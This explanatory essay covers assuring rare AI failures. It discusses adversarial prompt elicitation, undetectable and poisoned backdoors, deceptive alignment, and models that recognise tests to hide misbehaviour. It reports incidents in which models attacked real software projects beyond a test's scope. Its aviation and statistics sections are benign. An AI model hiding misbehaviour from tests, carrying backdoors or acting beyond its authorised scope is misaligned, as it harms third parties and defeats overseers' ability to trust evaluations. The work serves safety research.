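The number of runs limits what such an experiment can show. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of small language models and found that training was generally very consistent, but a few runs were outliers. If one run in 100 produced a model with a much worse tail, an experiment with ten runs would have a 90% chance of missing it. An experiment with 75 runs, the number used in the jailbreak study, would still have a 47% chance of missing it.

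## What if the failure is chosen rather than random?

Repeated training runs can show how much rare failures vary by chance, but some failures happen because someone or something selects them. Attackers look for inputs that make a model fail, a dishonest trainer could make the model fail on chosen inputs, and a model might behave badly only when it sees no sign of a test. Statistical forecasters mostly treat rare failures as random, whereas cryptographers and ARC's researchers want assurances that hold even if an adversary chose the failures.

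Suppose a program fails on exactly one of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings of 128 bits. If users type random strings, each string has a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of causing a failure, so in practice nobody will see one. If one user knows the string, that user can make the program fail at any time. A test on random strings would almost certainly find no failure in either case.

When an attacker chooses the inputs, the risk depends on whether any dangerous inputs exist and how hard they are to find, rather than on how common they are, as it does when failures are random. Estimates that treat the tested inputs as representative measure only how common dangerous inputs are. Distribution-shift bounds don't help, because an attacker can raise the probability of a dangerous input from almost zero to one.

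### Long prompts and rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect that users can bring out rare behaviour. They write a language model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone types a prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem needs two assumptions:

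- The bad part behaves badly after every prompt, with an average score of at most γ, a number below zero.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. However long the text from the bad part gets, its next sentence is more probable under the bad part than under the good one, by more than β nats on average.

Then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

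(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof relies on how a prompt changes the weights of the two parts. The odds of the bad part start at about α. Each sentence typical of that part multiplies them by about e^β, so after n sentences they are about αe^(βn), which eventually exceeds any limit.

With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.01, the formula gives (20.7 + 4.6 + 1.4)/5, or 5.3 sentences. Making the bad part another billion times rarer adds only about four sentences, and best-of-100 sampling adds about one more. So if the assumptions hold, training that makes bad behaviour extremely rare in ordinary use gives little protection against someone who is trying to elicit that behaviour.

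Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family. They estimated from a fitted curve that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's agreeableness, which was close to what they observed. They could not extract the bad part of a real model, so they trained a separate model to stand in for it. They also estimated that β was five times larger after safety training than before, and conjectured that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

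The theorem requires the model to have a persistently bad part with a fixed weight α. A nonzero probability of bad behaviour is not enough, although Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour with a nonzero probability. If a model writes a harmful sentence with probability one in a billion after every possible text, no prompt can make harm more probable. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no such part. A part with weight α that kept writing harmful sentences would give a run of n of them a probability of roughly α or more, but in this model the probability is 10⁻⁹ⁿ, which soon falls below any fixed α.

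The theorem's relevance therefore depends on whether safety training leaves a complete bad persona inside the model or only isolated slips. Wolf and colleagues present the mixture as one choice that makes analysis possible, and leave testing how well it describes real models to later work. Successful jailbreaks make the idea plausible. The theorem also assumes that prompts can be as long as the formula requires and that nothing adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. It doesn't cover a separate program that blocks harmful replies.

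### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who controls the training can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a network for approving loans. The bank can easily check the network's accuracy on its own records. But the company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by altering it very slightly. Ordinary applications would almost never trigger the backdoor, so the network's average accuracy would be the same.

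They prove that such backdoors can be undetectable in two senses, which differ in what the tester is allowed to see.

| | Black-box undetectability | White-box undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | The ability to run the network on any input | The weights, the training data and the random numbers behind the training |
| What no efficient tester can do | Find an input on which the clean and backdoored networks differ | Tell a backdoored network from a clean one |
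| Networks covered | Any classifier | Two kinds with a single hidden layer of random weights |
| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding patterns hidden in random data, are hard |

The black-box construction uses *digital signatures*, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored network contains a signature checker that takes over the output when part of the input is a valid signature. Signatures require only *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide it, but they still couldn't find an input that sets it off.

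The white-box construction hides the mechanism as well. One version uses a network with a layer of cosines whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the correct training procedure on the correct data, but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the network's answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems so hard that cryptographers base quantum-resistant encryption on them. However, the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can find the key by subtracting one from the other.

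#### What the theorems rule out

If the assumptions are right, no efficient audit can take any finished network and reliably detect a backdoor. The results also limit formal verification. Suppose a training method of the white-box kind produces networks that no small change to an input can fool. An attacker could produce a similar-looking network that has a failure close to every input. A fast verifier that certified the honest networks but never the attacker's would tell them apart, which the theorem rules out. So a fast verifier that never makes a false guarantee could almost never certify the honest networks either.

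Randomised smoothing avoids this limit because it changes how people use the network and doesn't require them to evaluate it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a similar method neutralises backdoors that change the input much less than the added noise does. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that makes larger changes.

The theorems show that a malicious trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor, but not that ordinary training by gradient descent would ever produce one by accident. Random numbers that nobody has tampered with would almost never contain the secret pattern. The white-box proof also covers only networks far simpler than a language model, and whether those backdoors would survive further training is still an open question. The signature backdoors can survive it, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so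 that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent no longer changes it.

The bank could instead supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. Producing the proof would take much more work than the training itself, and the approach wouldn't help a bank that also relied on the company to design the procedure.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

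Even if nobody can tell that a network has a backdoor, someone might recognise the input that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
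4. The defender gets either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class. If the VC dimension is a million and ε is one in a trillion, the product is one in a million. So a rarer backdoor is easier for the defender to catch, although it is harder to find by testing. The defender trains many new functions, each on a fresh sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs labelled by the suspect function. Each sample has about an 80% chance of containing no altered input, so most of the new functions learn the normal behaviour. If most of them disagree with the suspect function about the input in question, the defender rejects it. The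 method is far from practical, because each sample in this example would contain 200 billion inputs.

Defenders with limited computing power can still succeed if the class is efficiently *learnable*, meaning that a fast algorithm can approximate any function in it from examples. For some classes, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the answer at the end of the branch. About one random input in a billion reaches the end of a given branch with 30 questions. A very rare exception has to involve a long branch, so the defender can reject inputs that end up on one. This is encouraging for ARC, where all four of the paper's authors worked, because the defence uses the function's structure and needs no examples.

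But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The proof assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs behave the same, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The backdoored circuit in the proof differs from the original on a single input. Even with that input and the complete circuit, an efficient defender can't detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. Large neural networks can compute the same function as any such circuit, so no efficient defence works for all large networks either. However, unlike useful networks, the original function in the proof is designed to look random.

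#### Attackers who can only poison data

A poisoner who controls some training examples has less power than someone who controls the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who can convey their secret rule only through the labels of the training data. Training can install the rule only by learning it from labelled examples, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. If training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

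Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. These results are consistent with the earlier theorems, because Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker works through the random numbers or the weights, while Christiano and colleagues' attacker chooses the function directly.

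But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which usually come from a red team or an incident investigation. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after a backdoor has begun to cause failures, and less useful against a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

### Obfuscated weights and the training run

Obfuscation is a serious problem for ARC's plan to analyse weights. In a personal overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers concedes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. The matching sampling principle doesn't solve this, because it assumes that a suitable explanation exists but includes no method for extracting one from obfuscated weights.

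ARC already plans to watch the training run, and hopes that doing so would reveal each structure before anything could hide it. The researcher cites AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. A short program and a random seed could in principle reproduce it completely, so the process that produced its weights is open to inspection even if the finished weights are impossible to interpret.

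This reply is reasonable for a developer who trains a model from scratch, but it doesn't help a company that downloads a finished one. Watching the training may not be enough either if someone has tampered with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who sees those numbers and knows that the training followed the correct procedure, so the developer would have to generate the numbers independently.

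The larger problem is that nobody can yet do what ARC proposes. The researcher says ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Models that recognise tests

The model itself could also choose when to fail. The Alignment Research Center calls a model *deceptively aligned* if it has harmful aims but pretends to be harmless, for example during training. The center hopes to catch such a model through its mistakes. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests would probably mistake a few for real situations, and a good enough estimate of its failure probability would reveal this.

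The Alignment Research Center also points out that a model could escape detection without recognising tests. It could do harm at random, but so rarely that it would probably pass every test and still cause a catastrophe eventually.

No one has proved that any current model is pursuing such a plan, but there is good evidence that models notice tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access when the model tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

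Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to complete an unauthorised attack in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another later Anthropic model, never did. The later Anthropic models also raised the possibility of a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend) much more often in their written reasoning than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment and how much to better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

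Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted to complete an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour in such tests as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated.

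Asking a model what it would do cannot replace a realistic test. In another experiment, which recreated the original incident, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people.

#### What this does to test results

Suppose a model fails with probability p when it takes a situation for real, and never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of tests, its failure rate in testing is

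(1 − r) × p

With p at 1% and r at 99.9%, the failure rate in testing is one in 100,000, so the model has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it does, the rule of three would put its failure rate below one in 1,000, although the rate in real use is one in 100. A larger test wouldn't solve the problem, because even a million tests, with about ten failures, would only give a fairly accurate estimate of the failure rate in testing.

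Testers could correct the result if they knew r, but r is hard to measure. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on models' written reasoning or their answers to questions, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can also try to reduce r. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test transcripts that the models studied could not reliably distinguish from real use.

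Even a perfectly realistic test could miss sabotage if it offered the model no good opportunity. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models in 2025, but it cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Testing is still useful despite these problems, since the tests did show how often Mythos 5 would attack. A failure in a realistic test is strong evidence of a problem, but a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety if the model may know that it is being tested.

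### Planted failures and better proofs

Independent teams could train models with hidden harmful behaviour to test whether auditors can find it. UK AISI ran such an exercise, called an *auditing game*, to compare ten methods for detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests. For the exercise to provide evidence about rare failures, the triggers for the harmful behaviour should be too rare for random testing to find. The auditors should also get some unaltered models, to measure how often they raise false alarms, but not the original version of any altered model to compare it with.

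The number of hidden behaviours would limit what success could show. If there were 20 and auditors found them all, we could be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise during ordinary training. Still, repeated success against teams that knew the auditors' methods would be much better evidence than a clean test record. Repeated failure would show that reading a model's weights and activity can't yet support claims about what it will never do.

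The existing theorems cover malicious trainers, simple networks or functions designed to look random. Mathematicians could remove much of the worry about cryptography by proving that ordinary training, with untampered data and random numbers, can't produce obfuscated behaviour. But if they proved that white-box undetectable backdoors can survive the full training of a deep network, the worry would become much more serious, at least for anyone who uses a model that someone else has trained.

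## How strong must an assurance be?

Even if auditors found every planted failure, people would still disagree about how much assurance is enough. Some want a claim that covers every input. Others would accept a very small failure probability, or evidence that a system is less dangerous than whatever it replaces. A driverless car that caused one fatal accident in 200 million miles would fail the strictest standard, because some inputs lead to a death. But it would cause fatal accidents about half as often as human drivers, if people cause about one per 100 million miles.

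The right standard depends partly on the harm. The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must never happen, such as destroying all life on Earth. By this definition, a driverless car that hits a pedestrian has done something undesirable but not catastrophic. Comparing a system's failure rate with the existing human rate works well for driverless cars. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the similar example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Comparison is much less useful for a harm that has never happened, because there is no existing rate to beat.

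Comparisons can also take a lot of evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a target of 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it meets that target. A new version needs fewer miles if assessors have good reason to think it is no worse than an old version with a clean record.

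### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains one origin of this figure in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, a total of about ten million hours. Each aircraft has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, which makes 100 possible failures. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, each of these has about a 1% chance of happening in the fleet's lifetime, so the expected number of catastrophic failures is one.

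Even this strict figure is an average. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, has engineers calculate an "Average Probability per Flight Hour", which could be low even if a few unusual flights were dangerous.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish such rates for software (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, so testers with one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

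Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, six fixes lowered a program's failure rate to about 8 in 10,000 inputs, but the required rate was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. But if the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of producing none, and the testers might wrongly conclude that failures were independent. When researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on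 a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

#### What a failure-free record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with new evidence. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we start with no useful beliefs about its failure rate. With their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

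t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, we must already have seen a billion. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby applies this reasoning to the Airbus A320 family. A hundred million hours without a catastrophic software failure would give about even odds for the next hundred million hours, but only a 9% chance for the next billion.

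A developer's good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and we began with no idea how reliable it was, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes.

Testing time may be less of an obstacle for AI, because developers can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would accumulate 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup is trustworthy and recognises every failure. They also said their earlier work had not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and the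 evidence.

### What aviation certifiers do

Certifiers use the industry's guidelines, DO-178C, which list objectives for reviewing, documenting and testing software. They don't try to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, by Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, lists the number of objectives alongside the tolerable failure rates.

| Software level | Worst result of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Number of objectives |
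|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 |

Moving from level B to level A cuts the tolerable failure rate a hundredfold but adds only two objectives, although more of the checks must be independent of the developers. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability, then accepting a weaker kind of evidence because nobody could demonstrate that probability.

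Yet the system has worked well. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Flight-control software later contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, but flying remains extremely safe. Rushby partly credits factors outside the guidelines: investigators study every accident, airliners resemble one another, major changes come 10 or 20 years apart, and the few companies involved have long experience. AI developers release new models every few months and have no comparable history, so adopting aviation's guidelines would probably not reproduce its safety record.

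#### The chance of having no faults

Rushby and others have a theory of why these objectives might justify confidence in a low failure rate. More checking makes it more probable that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, call this probability p and write the chance of surviving n flights as

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

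where q is the failure probability per flight if the software does have a fault. The first term doesn't shrink, however large n gets.

A prior belief of this kind makes a large difference. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a program is fault-free, and it has completed 1,000 flights without failing. The chance that it survives the next 9,000 is then at least 92.9%, whatever q is, compared with 10% under the earlier formula, which uses no prior beliefs. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certification works by repeating this step. Failure-free test flights justify a few months of service by a small fleet, and failure-free months justify a longer period with a larger one.

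The theory requires only that a language model have no faults that could cause failures as severe as the one in question. It is much easier to believe that a model has no tendency to plan a massacre than that it has no faults at all, which nobody should believe. The staged approach is less suitable if a first failure would be intolerable, or if a model might wait for a better opportunity.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

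Experts can rarely describe all their beliefs about a failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask an expert for just one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000". They then find the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement, a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

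Let y be the claimed limit and x the expert's doubt. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true, and 1 if it is false. The probability of failure on the next use is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The upper bound on a system's probability of failure can never be smaller than the expert's doubt about its failure rate. An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion uses can claim only that the probability of failure on the next use is at most about 1%.

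Successful tests quickly lower the worst-case probability of failure, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. For the expert with the limit of 1 in 2,000, this probability starts at 1.05% and falls to 0.057% after only 50 successful uses. By the same method, someone who was 99% sure of a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ would need about four million successful uses to claim a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on the next use, compared with three billion under the rule of three, which ignores prior beliefs.

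Partial theories of deep learning may contribute most to safety in this way. Interpretability, or a good theory of training, could raise confidence, without proof, that a model lacks a certain kind of flaw, and testing could supply the remaining evidence. But someone would have to justify the 99%, and nothing in the current science of neural networks supports that much confidence in a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

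A bound for the next use also doesn't necessarily give a good bound for millions of uses, because the most pessimistic beliefs may differ between the two cases. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out the worst case for long runs.

#### When more success lowers confidence

These calculations assume that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts this. If the assessor assumes independence, confidence approaches certainty as successes accumulate. Under some kinds of doubt, the most cautious justifiable confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the system is reliable or that the tests keep repeating one another, and a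 cautious assessor gives the second explanation more and more weight. A model that recognises when it is being tested could produce the same unbroken record.

Poor records can also make assessors too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can overrule a driverless car's plans. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. They show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that combine the two kinds of error, here as "four failures", even when they try to use the logs cautiously. A chatbot developer would make a similar mistake by counting needless refusals and harmful replies together.

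### Lowering the requirement

Another option is to design the wider system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Bishop and colleagues describe an example from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was called on, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted that figure, and later testing supported it. Demonstrating it at 99% confidence takes 4,602 successful trials.

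A developer could likewise put a simple spending limit or a human approval step around an AI agent. This works only if the backup fails independently of the system it protects, which is much more plausible for a simple electrical circuit than for another copy of the same model.

### Assuming the worst as a way of working

Some alignment researchers look for methods that work in the worst case even though they don't expect the worst to happen. Given a proposed training method, Paul Christiano tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces a dangerous model. If he finds one, he treats it as a reason to change the method. This lets him reject ideas without waiting for a real system to fail. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has pointed out that people assume the worst for several reasons, such as facing an adversary.

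Requiring a worst-case guarantee before releasing a product would demand more than any engineering field obtains. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, and recommends explicit claims about particular ones. Airliners carry passengers on much weaker evidence. But this is not a good objection to worst-case thinking as a research method, since an engineer can ask how a bridge might collapse under the worst imaginable load without promising that it will survive every load.

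The Alignment Research Center thinks a crude estimate would be enough to tell a harmless model from one that deliberately causes catastrophes. It also hopes a very weak detector could be useful in training. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and thieves can tamper with the cameras so skilfully that their tampering can be detected only one time in a trillion. The center hopes a developer could estimate and reduce even this tiny probability, and so train the system to protect the cameras without any examples of skilled tampering. This would not make the diamond safer if training reduced only the detectable tampering.

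### What current standards for machine learning ask for

Carmakers already have standards that cover AI. Salako and Muhammad explain that, under ISO 26262, carmakers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development and checking must be. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts this approach to AI components and gives guidance on building a convincing safety argument.

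Aviation has been slower. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), began work on machine learning in 2019. As of August 2025, it aimed to publish guidelines in June 2026 for developing and assuring machine-learning systems.

The car standards rely on tests, records of the development process, and arguments that connect this evidence to safety. Following them may make a vehicle much safer, but it doesn't prove that the vehicle is safe on every input or establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

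### A tolerable number and a track record

Much of the disagreement would be easier to resolve if governments named particular harms and agreed on a tolerable probability for each. Suppose they allowed a one in 10,000 chance per year that AI systems would help someone cause a certain kind of disaster, and divided this equally among ten developers, so that each was allowed one in 100,000. A developer whose chatbot handled a trillion messages a year would then need a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ per message. No foreseeable test could confirm a probability that low, so the developer would have to rely on other evidence or on barriers outside the model, or else not offer the service.

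People would also need to know whether safety estimates tend to be right. Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that even in ordinary software engineering, nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail because of a certain kind of flaw, and checking how many such systems had run without failing.

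AI developers could publish similar forecasts before each release, such as how often an agent will take a harmful action without permission. Independent investigators could then compare the forecasts with what happened. If developers gave each of 200 separate incidents a 1% chance, about two should occur. Ten would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic.

Such a record would test forecasting methods only on failures common enough to observe. Butler and Finelli warned that a method that does well at moderate failure rates may do badly at extremely low ones, and could even do worse there than a method that was less accurate at moderate rates.
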